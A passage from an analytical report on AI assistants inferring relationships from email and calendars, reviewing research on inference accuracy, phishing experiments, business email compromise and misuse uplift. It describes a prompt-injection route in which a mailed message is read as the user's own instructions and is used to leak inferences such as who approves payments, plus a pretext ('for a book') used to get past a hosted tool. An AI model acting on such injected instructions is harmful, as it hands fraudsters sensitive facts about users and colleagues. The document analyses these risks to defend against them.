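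### How few records an inference needs

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built to find out how much of a person's history a model needed when it inferred something correctly. The program reads each of the person's posts separately and extracts the people, places, jobs and habits mentioned, and the links between them. It stores these as a network, along with the post each item came from. When someone asks about the person's income, for example, the program retrieves the relevant part of the network, and a model (GPT-4o) answers and cites the items it used. The program can then trace those items to particular posts.

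The test covered traits of individuals, including relationship status, but not who was connected to whom. The program was right 86.7% of the time on invented users. On real comments from 208 users of the discussion site Reddit, it was right about age and sex 84.6% of the time, and the typical inference there rested on about 3% of a person's posts. In one invented example, the program inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and studying, none of which stated an income.

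To test whether the cited posts mattered, the researchers took 30 Reddit users the program had been right about, deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the network and asked again. The program was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts instead. So the cited posts mattered more than random ones, but the program was usually right without them because the same fact was implied elsewhere.

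It is technically possible for an assistant that reads a mailbox to show a user the few messages behind an inference such as "Ben approves payments". That is much better than a fluent explanation that may not match what the model relied on. But an employer who hid those messages to prevent the inference would probably fail.

### What messages don't show

Private messages are among the richest records of relationships, but models still misread them in a consistent way. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) studied 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The adolescents donated about 2.4 million private Instagram messages in total and filled in eight questionnaires about the past month. Ten models, running on the researchers' own secure computers, then predicted the answers from that month's messages.

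The models did best on things that happen in the messages themselves, such as insults, exclusion and conversations about mental health. They did badly on how the adolescents experienced their relationships. The researchers divided each questionnaire's range into four bands and checked whether the prediction was in the right one. Predictions of negative experiences with peers were in the right band 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the method. For support from friends, they were right 16% to 29% of the time, compared with about 25% for picking a band at random.

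Models often took a supportive message as proof that the recipient felt supported, even when the recipient had reported otherwise. Helping the models search for relevant messages improved most predictions but made those about support worse. The archive apparently didn't contain the information needed to judge whether someone felt supported.

Even the good results are less impressive than they look, because a model can land close to everyone's score by guessing near the average. The predictions barely tracked which adolescents were better or worse off. The correlation between predicted and reported scores (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none) reached 0.38 at best, for conversations about mental health, and was between −0.23 and 0.06 for five of the eight questionnaires.

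Trust, much like felt support, is hard to infer from messages. Ana's mailbox shows that Ben answers her, but she would have to say herself whether she trusts him. Authority may be easier to infer, because approving a payment leaves a record.

That guess remains untested, since no research published in 2026 appears to test whether a model can infer trust or authority from email, office chat or other workplace records. The closest 2026 paper is *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, which had models estimate what people know about from their messages on Slack, an office chat service, and compared the results with people's own ratings. This doesn't measure authority, since the expert on payments may not be the person who approves them. Guan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wu, Goldwasser and colleagues on identifying who holds power in a conversation, which is closer to the question but uses dialogue,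 not email. *PIVOTSBench* (2026) uses video, but it allows for one-sided relationships by asking models to predict how each of two people sees the other.

### One partner among 200 contacts

All these percentages come from datasets in which researchers chose how common each relationship would be. In FriendBench, half of the pairs knew each other. The most sensitive relationships are rare in a real contact list, so an accuracy figure means something different there.

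Suppose Ana has 200 contacts, one of whom is her partner. An assistant checks each contact with a test that catches 90% of partners and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag the real partner 0.9 times on average. It will also flag 5% of the other 199, which is about 10 people. The share of flags that are right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 × 199) = 0.9 / 10.85 ≈ 8%.

In this example, about eleven of every twelve relationships the test flags are wrong. None of the systems above has shown anything close to a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate on this task, so the example is generous.

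An assistant could do better by naming only the contact most likely to be a person's partner, as the program that ranked Facebook friends did. That limits the damage to one wrong name, but it also produces a name for people who have no partner.

It could also combine several signs. Each flag from this test multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18. The odds start at 1 to 199, so one flag raises them to 18 to 199. If a second, independent test of the same quality flags the same contact, the odds become 324 to 199, a probability of 62%, and a third flag raises the probability to 97%. But signs in a mailbox are rarely independent. The shift rota causes Ana and Dev's frequent messages, constant replies and late hours, so these don't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

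The problem gets worse when the question covers a whole organisation, for example when an employer asks which staff have fallen out. An office of 200 people contains 19,900 possible pairs. If 20 of those pairs are feuding, the same test correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 994 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right.

Useful questions tend to have higher base rates. Ana wants to know which of the six people she writes to about payments can approve one. If one of the six can, the same test is right about 78% of the time when it identifies someone as an approver (0.9 out of 1.15). She can also check the answer by asking Ben. The higher base rate is therefore some reason to treat "who approves this?" differently from "who is sleeping with whom?", apart from how private each answer is.

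### Why a confident wrong answer does harm

A cautious assistant would acknowledge when evidence is weak. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using scenarios from psychology. In one, emails between a boss and a coworker surge around the time of a promotion decision. Nine models and 100 people rated how strongly the events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning uncertain. Across this scenario and one about shop owners and prices, the average rating was 4.34 for people, 5.37 for the models, and 6.24 for GPT-5.2.

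The choice of 4 as the correct answer is debatable. A surge of emails before a promotion is some evidence that the two are linked, and a reasonable person might say 5. But the models inferred a stronger link than people did from the same facts.

The models did respond to evidence. GPT-5.2's rating dropped to 2.55 when the promotion decision in the story came before the emails, and rose to 6.98 when there was direct proof of a connection. But the models treated an ambiguous case almost like a proven one. Asking them to reason step by step reduced their average gap with people from about 24% to 11%. Ambiguous cases are normal in a mailbox, and an office assistant will see emails between a boss and a coworker every day.

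An assistant's frequent mistakes make it easier for people to deny its correct inferences about them, but only if the reader knows how often the assistant is wrong. An answer such as "Ana and Dev appear to be close; they message late at night most weeks" gives accurate reasons but no error rate. A suspicious partner who checks the mailbox will find the late messages and will probably end up more convinced.

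The person concerned would also find it hard to object. PRIVA-SEE's participants could mark an inference as wrong because the app showed it to them, but Dev never sees the answer about himself. Even if he did, he would have no false record to correct, because each message is genuine and only the conclusion is wrong. He would have to prove that he is not having an affair, which is hard however many documents he has.

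Other people may act on a mistaken inference. One PRIVA-SEE participant, whose income the app had overestimated, worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. At work, a manager who wrongly thinks two clerks are a couple may separate them, or stop one from checking the other's payments. Someone who wrongly believes that Ben can release money may send him urgent requests he can't deal with.

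A wrong inference can also turn into a record. Suppose Ana's successor asks the assistant for a summary of the team, and the summary wrongly describes Ana and Dev as close. The successor saves it in a shared folder. If someone later asks about Ana and Dev, the assistant can quote the summary, and a rule that restricts only inferred answers would allow it.

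## Does knowing a target's relationships make phishing more successful?

A thief who learns that Ben approves Ana's payments still has to persuade someone to pay. The usual method is phishing, or sending a deceptive message to obtain a password, a payment or access to a system. Security researchers call it spear phishing when the sender tailors the message to its recipient, for instance by mentioning their job or posing as someone they know. The case for guarding inferred relationships depends partly on how much they would help phishing succeed.

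Researchers have studied this question for two decades by sending simulated phishing messages to real people, usually with the help of a university's security staff. Most report a click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in the message. Some also count the people who then type in a password or other data, which is closer to real harm. The two counts can differ widely. In one experiment described below, 1,052 people clicked and only 463 entered anything on the page that opened.

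In the experiments, phishing messages that seemed to come from a friend or boss succeeded much more often than those that seemed to come from a stranger. It is less clear how much it helps to mention a relationship inside the message, and none of the experiments used relationships inferred from records.

### A message from a friend

In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues ran a phishing experiment on Indiana University students aged 18 to 24, described in *Social Phishing* (2005; journal version 2007). They collected tens of thousands of relationships from public pages on social networking sites and matched the names to the university's address book. They then emailed 487 students a message that appeared to come from a friend, and sent another 94 the same message from an invented person with a university address. The message linked to a page on a site that plainly did not belong to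 the university, which asked for the student's university username and password. The researchers counted a success only if the university's login system accepted the password, which they did not store.

When the message appeared to come from a friend, 72% of students (349) gave a working password, compared with 16% (15) when it came from a stranger. The stranger group was small, but its true rate is unlikely to be above 23%, and the friend group's is unlikely to be below 68%. This is the best-controlled evidence available on relationships and phishing, because both groups got the same message and only the sender differed.

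The size of the effect may not carry over to other people or to today. The researchers picked students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, because they wanted a sample that resembled phishing victims rather than students in general. Few people had received phishing training in 2005. Forging a friend's address was also easier then, because many mail systems now check whether a message came from the domain it claims. An attacker today might have to hijack the friend's account to get the same effect.

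Men also gave up their passwords more often when the friend was a woman (68%) than when the friend was a man (53%). For women, the friend's gender made almost no difference (76% when the friend was a woman and 78% when the friend was a man).

A third result came from a programming mistake. The researchers had planned to send some students a message that a group of friends had supposedly passed along. Instead, each student received a message addressed to somebody else, which named the student as its original author. The message made no sense when read carefully, yet 139 of 260 students (53%) gave a working password. The researchers had chosen unusually well-connected students for this test, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. Still, it suggests that a familiar set of names can make people trust a message even when the story around them is visibly wrong.

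The students had published the information about their friendships themselves, but afterwards many were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts or address books, because they couldn't see how else a stranger would know who their friends were. The experiment also used the names of 810 people as senders without asking them. Some heard from puzzled friends and concluded that their own computers had a virus. Like Ben and Chloe, the 810 were third parties, involved only because they appeared on somebody's friend list.

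### A message from the boss

Authority matters more than friendship in an office. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of authority on 9,129 employees of a large American university, including student workers. Lateral phishing is phishing from a hijacked account to the account owner's colleagues. The researchers imitated it with messages that appeared to come from inside the university. A communications professional wrote half of the messages and GPT-4 wrote the rest, but the apparent sender mattered much more than the writer. The figures below combine both sets of messages.

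| Apparent sender | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own supervisor | 3,031 | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| A university-wide address | 3,070 | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| An employee the recipient did not know | 3,028 | 4.7% | 1.1% |

People clicked the link in the supervisor's message four to five times as often as the one in the unknown colleague's, and entered data ten times as often. About half of those who clicked the supervisor's link then entered data, compared with 23% for the unknown colleague's. Counting only clicks would therefore have understated the effect of the relationship.

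The messages also differed in topic. The supervisor asked for information about professional development, a normal request from a supervisor. The unknown colleague offered a job, and the university's security team describes fake job offers as the most common phishing it sees. Staff also received a weekly email about current scams. Some of the tenfold difference must come from people recognising a familiar trick, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much.

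The researchers sent a questionnaire to all 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.77 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their trust, 4.51 to having felt confident about the sender's identity, and only 3.43 to urgency. Several said they had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day. The timing was a coincidence, but someone who could read the supervisor's mailbox or calendar could time the email to follow such a conversation.

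People who supervised others were more careful with mail from their own boss. About 6.5% of them entered data, compared with 10.9% across the whole university. Perhaps they know better what a supervisor would ask for.

Rank can persuade people even when they have no relationship with the sender. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the US military academy at West Point in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. A phisher may therefore need to know only that an organisation has colonels, not whom a particular cadet obeys.

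### Why the sender matters so much

For *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* (2017), Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth recruited 1,255 people, mostly German university students, for what they called a survey of internet habits. In January 2014 they sent them a link from an invented sender to supposed photographs of a New Year's Eve party, then asked why they had or hadn't clicked. Among people who received the link by email, 194 of 975 (20%) clicked, compared with 119 of 280 (42.5%) on Facebook, though the two groups came from different universities and the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

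Of the 502 people who said they hadn't clicked and explained why, 254 (51%) gave the unknown sender as a reason. Only three pointed out that dangerous messages can also come from someone they know. Being wary of strangers doesn't protect people against a message from a friend or a boss, which probably explains much of what happened in Indiana.

Among the 117 people who explained why they had clicked, the most common reasons were curiosity (34%) and the message fitting their situation (27%). Nineteen (16%) thought they knew or might know the sender. One had a friend with the same first name. Another had met a lot of new people at New Year and assumed the sender was one of them. These recipients made the connection themselves, so a phisher can sometimes benefit from a relationship without knowing anything about it.

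The same group had run a similar experiment the previous year, in which the message addressed people by their first name. In that experiment, 56% of people clicked by email, compared with 20% when the greeting was anonymous. On Facebook, where anyone can see a person's name, the rates were about the same in both years (38% and 42.5%). Benenson and colleagues suspect that the first name explains the difference by email. They may be right, but this is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in season, party and participants.

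### Personal details without relationships

Language models have made it easy to write a different phishing message for every recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues at USENIX Security in 2026, is the largest test of whether such messages work. It covered 7,741 staff at a German technical university, as part of the university's regular phishing training. About half of the staff had public information attached to their email addresses, and most of this group received a message that a model had written using that information. The rest of the staff received one of two generic messages.

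| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 messages sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rows, it is 10.4%.

The researchers conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate (10.0% against an average of 3.9%). That estimate is probably too high, because everyone who got a personalised message had a public presence, while most of those who got a generic one did not. Of the 600 people with a public presence who got a generic message, about 6% clicked. Personalisation therefore seems to have somewhat less than doubled the click rate among comparable people.

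The human's 24.2% rate comes from only 99 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%. Even 17% is well above the models' result. The human, a security researcher, had the same information as the models and wrote better messages with it. Czybik and colleagues used modest models that they could run on their own computers. The models of late 2026 are much better writers, so the gap may well have closed.

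Having more information about a target did not raise click rates. The researchers divided the recipients of model-written messages into three groups by the length of the profile a model had compiled about them. Click rates were 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. People with the longest profiles clicked on generic messages between 5% and 6% of the time, so personalisation made almost no difference for them. Messages based on long profiles used slightly fewer of the profile's facts and strayed further from them. People with a large public presence may also be more used to hearing from strangers, though there is only weak evidence of this in the data on generic messages.

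The experiment has almost no value as a test of relationships, because the recipients had no relationship with the supposed senders, who were invented outsiders writing about academic matters such as conferences and training. The personal facts were also mainly professional. The university had warned everyone about the phishing exercise a week beforehand, which probably lowered all the rates.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, February 2026) reports a smaller experiment that came a little closer to testing relationships. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the control group, which received an adapted spam message, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for messages by human experts, 54% for messages by an AI system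 working alone, and 56% when a human checked the system's work.

The experts used only the recipient's field of study, while the AI system built a profile of each person from public sources, which could include their recent projects, collaborators and acquaintances. If knowing a collaborator's name were a great advantage, the system should have beaten the experts, and it didn't. But each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on that comparison is roughly 28 percentage points either way, and the study could have missed a substantial advantage. A formatting error makes the comparison even harder to interpret. It changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and for unknown reasons 72% of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 38% of the other 13.

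About 40% of recipients in the AI groups who explained their reaction said that personalisation had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender. This fits what cautious students told Benenson and colleagues, and suggests that personal details only partly make up for an unfamiliar sender.

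Click rates from different experiments can't be compared. People clicked on AI-written personal messages 54% of the time in one experiment and 10% in the other, and much of the difference is probably because the first group expected marketing emails and the second expected phishing. Only comparisons within an experiment can show how much a detail or a relationship adds to the click rate.

### Mentioning a coworker

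The experiment that comes closest to isolating relationship details, reported in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), was a survey of 180 working adults in the United States who were told that every message in it was fake. Each participant supplied facts about their job, including a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight messages per person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each message was and chose what they would do with it, which gave 1,436 usable ratings.

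| Information available to the model | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Workplace, name, job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| The same, plus job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| The same, plus a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The rise from 31.9% to 43.0% reflects all of the added details together, not just the coworker. Only the last step, from 36.3% to 43.0%, added a relationship, and it added a project at the same time. Francia and colleagues compared each level with the lowest one and did not test the last step by itself. If every rating were independent, the increase from that step could be anywhere from zero to about 14 percentage points. The same people rated messages at all four levels, so an analysis that accounted for this might give a narrower range. The best estimate for now is that adding a coworker and a project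 together raised stated willingness by about 7 points, much less than the 56-point difference between the friend and the stranger in the Indiana study.

The two figures measure different things, though. In Indiana the message seemed to come from the friend, while none of the messages in this survey seemed to come from the coworker. Most often, the model had an invented person mention the coworker by name. Mentioning a mutual acquaintance is a weaker use of a relationship than impersonating someone, and the survey participants also knew that the messages were fake.

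The researchers later sorted the messages by apparent sender. Participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of the messages where a named person mentioned the coworker, 35.1% of the other messages from a named person, and 31.0% of those from a department or other body. This comparison can't show that mentioning the coworker caused the difference, because the model chose the type of sender rather than the researchers assigning it at random. All 300 messages in the 47.3% group also came from the highest level of detail, where the model had the participant's duties and project too, while most of the other messages contained less information.

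At the highest level, participants would have opened the link in 154 of the 358 messages. The 300 messages in the 47.3% group account for 142 of those. That leaves 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is lower than the rate for messages that used only the workplace. Those 58 may have done badly because they had no named coworker to make them credible. Or the model may have mentioned the coworker smoothly when someone's job involved a lot of teamwork and written something stilted when it didn't, in which case the job explains the result and the name adds little. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which messages mention the coworker and keeping everything else the same.

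Francia and colleagues also asked participants to explain their reactions to the messages they found most and least convincing. Personal relevance came up in 329 comments, and in 109 of them (33%) it made the message less convincing. Most of these people had noticed a wrong or vague detail, such as a reference to lesson plans the participant never writes or an events team the workplace doesn't have. The participants had entered the basic facts themselves, so the errors came mainly from details the model added. A wrong detail shows that the sender doesn't know the person they claim to know. Of 62 comments about the channel used to send the message, 58 were negative, for example because a real colleague would have used the office chat or telephoned.

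Among people who didn't want to open the link, 37% would have reported the message as phishing at the lowest level of detail, compared with 28% at the highest. More of them would have just deleted the detailed message. If that happens in real offices, a detailed message does some damage even when it fails, because the security team hears about it less often.

Laboratory evidence offers some support for the idea that more information helps a deceiver. Francia and colleagues summarise an experiment from *Personalized persuasion* (Xu, Singh and Rajivan, 2023) in which people who wrote deceptive messages fooled more of their targets if they knew more about them than if they knew very little. The finding concerns information in general, and relationships are only one kind.

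### Declared and derived relationships

In every experiment that used a real relationship, someone had declared it. Students had listed their friends on public pages, the university had published who reported to whom, and Francia's participants had typed in a coworker's name. If an assistant instead infers from 22 emails that Ben approves payments, the experimental results might not apply, for several reasons.

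The most obvious is accuracy. A declared relationship is nearly always right, while the systems in the last section were often wrong. How much this matters depends on what a mistake costs. Let r be the share of people who fall for a message that uses a correct relationship, w the share who fall for one that uses a wrong relationship, and n the share who fall for a message that uses none. If the inference is right a fraction a of the time, using it helps the phisher when

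a·r + (1 − a)·w > n, which means a > (n − w) / (r − w).

For mentioning a coworker, r = 43% and n = 36%. If a wrong name cuts the rate to w = 20%, the inference has to be right about 70% of the time before it is worth using. For impersonating a friend, r = 72% and n = 16%. If a wrong friend cuts the rate to w = 10%, the inference has to be right only about 10% of the time. These values for w are made up because no experiment has measured them, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Unreliable inferences would be quite valuable for choosing whom to impersonate but nearly useless for adding a convincing detail. In the test on people's own phones, participants rated 49% of the inferences fully accurate, which lies between the two thresholds.

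The friend figures come from a 2005 experiment on unusually exposed students, so in an office in 2026 the inference would probably need to be right more than 10% of the time. But the effect would have to be much smaller to change the overall conclusion. If the friend's message had a 30% success rate and the other two figures stayed the same, the inference would still need to be right only 30% of the time.

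Inferred relationships also tend to differ from the two that researchers have tested, friend and supervisor. An assistant might report that Ben answers Ana's payment emails within minutes, that Chloe steps in when he is away, or that two managers have stopped speaking. A payment request is probably more likely to succeed if it appears to come from the right approver, just as the professional development request seemed to benefit from appearing to come from the right supervisor, but nobody has measured this. Nor has anyone tested whether knowing about a feud or a recent absence helps a phisher, though the questionnaire answers about having discussed the topic that same day suggest that timing could matter a lot.

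A third difference is secrecy. Anyone could have looked up the students' friends or the university's reporting lines, but outsiders can't normally see who covers for whom in Ana's office, so a recipient may take a mention of it as proof that the sender works there. The Indiana students who thought the researchers had hacked their email seem to have reasoned this way, though only after the fact. Private knowledge might therefore be more persuasive than public knowledge. It could also be less persuasive, because people may find it odd when a message spells out something colleagues normally leave unsaid.

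The experiments also don't measure how relationships could help a thief choose whom to write to. In all of them, the researchers chose the recipients and then counted how many fell for the message. But much of the value of knowing that Ben approves payments is that the thief can write to Ben. Suppose that an office has 200 people, that one of them can release a payment, and that each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting a fake request to the security team. The chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 30,000 (0.95²⁰⁰) if the thief writes to everybody, and 95% if the thief writes only to Ben. Ben is equally likely to fall for the request in both cases, so an experiment that measures click rates would find no benefit from the inference.

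Evidence from real attacks is mixed. Bethany and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Ho and others of 113 million emails sent by employees at 92 organisations. Most attackers who had hijacked an account sent generic messages from it, although they could have read the owner's mail and tailored them. These attacks still succeeded often enough to spread to further accounts. The attackers may not have tailored their messages because reading a mailbox took time, which language models have since greatly reduced. But the security team at Bethany's university noticed that attackers who took over a supervisor's account tended to write to the supervisor's recent contacts, especially direct reports. A list of recent contacts is a very crude derived relationship, requiring no inference beyond sorting by date, yet the attackers evidently thought it was worth using.

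A survey like Francia's could fill part of the gap without sending anyone a phishing email. Researchers would show participants messages with the same topic and sender, randomly varying whether a message used a relationship the participant had declared, one that a model had correctly inferred from their records, one that it had inferred wrongly, or none. That would measure w and show whether inferred relationships are as persuasive as declared ones. It would not measure the benefit of choosing the right target.

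The table sets out what each experiment adds. Percentages are clicks unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Relationships | Personalisation in general | Derived inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | Same message: 72% gave passwords to a friend, 16% to a stranger | Not tested separately | Not tested; students had listed their friends publicly |
| Bethany and colleagues | 10.9% entered data for a supervisor, 1.1% for an unknown colleague, but topics differed | Not tested separately | Not tested; reporting lines came from a public directory |
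| Benenson and colleagues | Half of those who didn't click cited an unknown sender | First names may help by email, judging from two separate studies | Not tested; the sender knew nothing about recipients |
| Czybik and colleagues | Hardly tested; senders were invented outsiders | 10.0% against 3.9%, or about 10% against 6% among similar people | Not tested; public facts, mostly professional |
| Heiding and colleagues | No visible gain from knowing collaborators, in very small groups | 54–56% against 12% | Not tested; profiles came from public sources |
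| Francia and colleagues | Stated willingness rose from 36.3% to 43.0% with a coworker and project | Stated willingness rose from 31.9% to 43.0% across all details | Not tested; participants supplied the coworker's name |

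## Who could do more harm with an assistant's inferences?

The phishing experiments measured how well a message works. The harm an assistant's answer adds also depends on who asks for it and what they could have done without it. A thief who has spent a week reading Ana's mail already knows that Ben approves her payments, so the answer adds nothing. A thief who broke in ten minutes ago learns something valuable. Security researchers call this difference uplift, and a simple formula for it is

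uplift = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L.

N is the number of times people misuse the answer in a year, p₁ is the chance that a misuse succeeds with the answer, p₀ is the chance that it would have succeeded without it, and L is the loss from each success. The difference p₁ − p₀ matters most, because the answer adds no harm if the criminal would have succeeded anyway, however large the loss.

Any values for p₁ and p₀ are guesses, but real cases give some idea of which guesses are reasonable.

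### An outsider with public data

This person has no account at Ana's company. They have what anyone can find, such as staff profiles on networking sites, press releases and conference programmes. An assistant could combine these to infer who works for whom, and might notice that a supplier thanked Ben in its newsletter for sorting out an invoice.

A hosted assistant, which runs on a company's own computers, can refuse to do this. But the outsider can download a model and run it at home, where nobody can make it refuse. Fairly modest models are probably good enough, since both the phone study and the German phishing experiment used them. For this outsider, p₀ is the success rate with the downloaded model, so the uplift from the hosted one is only the difference in quality between the two.

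That difference may be larger for some people than for others. *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) describes the case of Cameron Wagenius, a former soldier and capable hacker. According to prosecutors, while awaiting sentence in a federal prison, he used other inmates' email accounts to ask people outside to put questions to a commercial AI tool, including questions about weaknesses in the kind of software the prison used. He sometimes claimed the questions were for a book he was writing. The government knew of no evidence that he had exploited anything.

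The questions weren't about relationships, but the episode still illustrates that some wrongdoers depend on hosted tools because they lack the equipment, skill or patience to run their own. It also suggests that an assistant shouldn't put much weight on a person's stated reason for asking, since it's easy to invent a book.

The clearest example of someone harvesting relationships from public pages is still the 2005 Indiana experiment, in which the "attackers" were researchers. Real frauds are harder to classify. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes two cases. In March 2025, an older property buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from the title company, which handles the money in an American property sale, with instructions for wiring more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. In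 August, the buyers of a house wired more than $449,000 after someone impersonated their attorneys by email.

In each case the criminals knew that a particular buyer was dealing with a particular firm. They may have worked this out from public traces of the sale. But the FBI calls the title company's email "compromised", which suggests that someone had broken into an account. Someone with that access has quite different needs from someone relying on public traces.

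### Someone inside a mailbox

A thief who has taken over Ana's account already has every record her assistant could use, so the assistant would only make the search faster. Working through Ana's six weeks of headers takes an afternoon, but a senior manager's mailbox might take days, and the thief has only until somebody notices the break-in. An assistant could answer "who pays, who approves, and who covers when they're away?" in seconds.

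Running a private model helps this thief less than it helps the outsider. The thief would have to copy the mail out first, which takes time and may set off an alarm, while the mailbox's hosted assistant is already connected to everything. A refusal by that assistant should therefore matter more with this thief than with the outsider.

Some attackers use prompt injection. Without logging in, they send Ana a message containing instructions that her assistant may mistake for her own. Such an attacker starts with none of Ana's mail, so p₀ is close to zero. Inferences are also unusually easy to steal this way because they are short. Getting thousands of emails out of a company unnoticed is difficult, but the four words "Ben approves, Chloe covers" contain much of what a payment fraudster would want from them.

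Criminals usually make money from this information through business email compromise, in which they pose as a colleague, supplier or adviser, often from a hijacked account, to redirect a payment. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused higher total losses. Some cases are much larger than the average. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon lost over $6 million to the same fraudulent bank account as the Missouri buyer. The bank issued a recall of the wire once the fraud was discovered.

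Most of the money from these frauds moves by wire transfer, according to the news site CyberScoop. A company wire normally needs someone with authority to send it and, in many offices, someone else to approve it, so the approver's identity is more useful to a thief than most other facts in a mailbox.

Complaints about this fraud rose by 16% from 2024 to 2025 and losses rose by 10%, but losses in 2025 were only 3% higher than in 2023. If assistants were already making this fraud much more profitable, the FBI would probably have recorded a steeper rise. But Google and Microsoft didn't announce most of the relationship features described above until 2026, so any effect would appear in later figures, which can be compared with these.

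The FBI also counts complaints that mention AI. Of these, 135 involved business email compromise, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the total. This is weak evidence that AI matters little, because victims can report a cloned voice or a suspiciously fluent email but can't know that a thief asked an assistant who approves payments. The fraudulent request Ben receives looks the same whether the thief spent two days reading to find that out or got the answer from an assistant in two seconds.

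Research on lateral phishing doesn't settle how much an assistant would help attackers. Most hijackers in the study of 113 million emails sent generic messages. If they did so because reading a mailbox was slow, an assistant would remove that obstacle and make much more harm possible. If generic messages worked well enough, an assistant would add little. The second explanation is more plausible for password theft, where almost any victim will do, than for payment fraud, where only a few people can release the money.

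### The same rule for two wrongdoers

Suppose an operator makes its hosted assistant refuse to name the person who approves payments. The table applies the formula to a year of misuse by each kind of thief. All the inputs are invented except the loss, which is the FBI's average.

| | Hijackers of mailboxes | Outsiders with public data |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses per year (N) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Success with the answer (p₁) | 6% | 0.50% |
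| Success without it (p₀) | 3% | 0.49% |
| Extra successful frauds | 30 | 1 |
| Loss per success (L) | $123,000 | $123,000 |
| Uplift | $3,690,000 | $123,000 |

When they have the answer, the hijackers succeed 60 times and take about $7.4 million, and the outsiders succeed 50 times and take about $6.2 million. A refusal that worked every time would prevent half of the hijackers' total and 2% of the outsiders', so the rule matters much more against the hijackers, even though the two groups steal similar amounts.

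The outsider's result depends almost entirely on p₀. The table assumes that nearly all outsiders have a downloaded model almost as good as the hosted one. If most of them were more like Wagenius in his cell, p₀ might be 0.25%, and the refusal would prevent 25 frauds worth about $3.1 million, nearly as much as for the hijackers. How many fraudsters run their own models therefore matters more than how clever the best hosted model is.

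The formula also has a flaw that matters for hijackers. It assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a tool that saves time lets people make more of them. Imagine a crew with 100 working days and plenty of stolen passwords. Reading a mailbox takes two days, so they get through 50. With an assistant's map each one takes half a day, so they get through 200. If 3% of attempts succeed either way, p₁ equals p₀ and the formula gives an uplift of zero. Yet the crew now pulls off 6 frauds instead of 1.5, and steals about $550,000 more. A better version is

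uplift = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × L,

where N₁ and N₀ are the number of attempts with and without the answer. Since speed is most of what an assistant offers a hijacker, the simpler formula will tend to understate the risk from them.

### Someone with every right to look

Employers, controlling partners and some stalkers don't need to break into anything. An employer typically runs the mail system. A partner may share a phone plan, a family calendar or a password that the other person once gave willingly. A stalker may be a former partner who still has one of these. Security systems are mainly designed to detect intruders, so this kind of access raises no alarm.

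An employer who wants to know which staff are talking to a union can search work email for the union's name, but careful employees keep the subject out of work email. Their pattern of meetings is harder to hide. For example, five people from different departments, with no project in common, might all start having lunch together in the same fortnight. An assistant connected to staff calendars could list groups like this for the employer.

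The employer could have asked a human analyst to do the same, but an analyst may refuse, warn the staff, or testify about it later. The assistant lets the employer avoid having a human witness, and p₀ is probably low for that reason more than for any technical one.

The answers would often be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 200 employees are organising, and that the employer uses the hypothetical test from earlier, which flags 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 9 organisers and about 10 people who have nothing to do with the union. A thief's fraud usually fails if the inference is wrong, but an employer who quietly declines to renew all 19 contracts still gets rid of the 9 organisers, and the other 10 people lose their jobs by mistake. The uplift formula counts only what the wrongdoer wanted to achieve, so when the wrongdoer doesn't mind being wrong, the harm to people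 falsely flagged has to be added.

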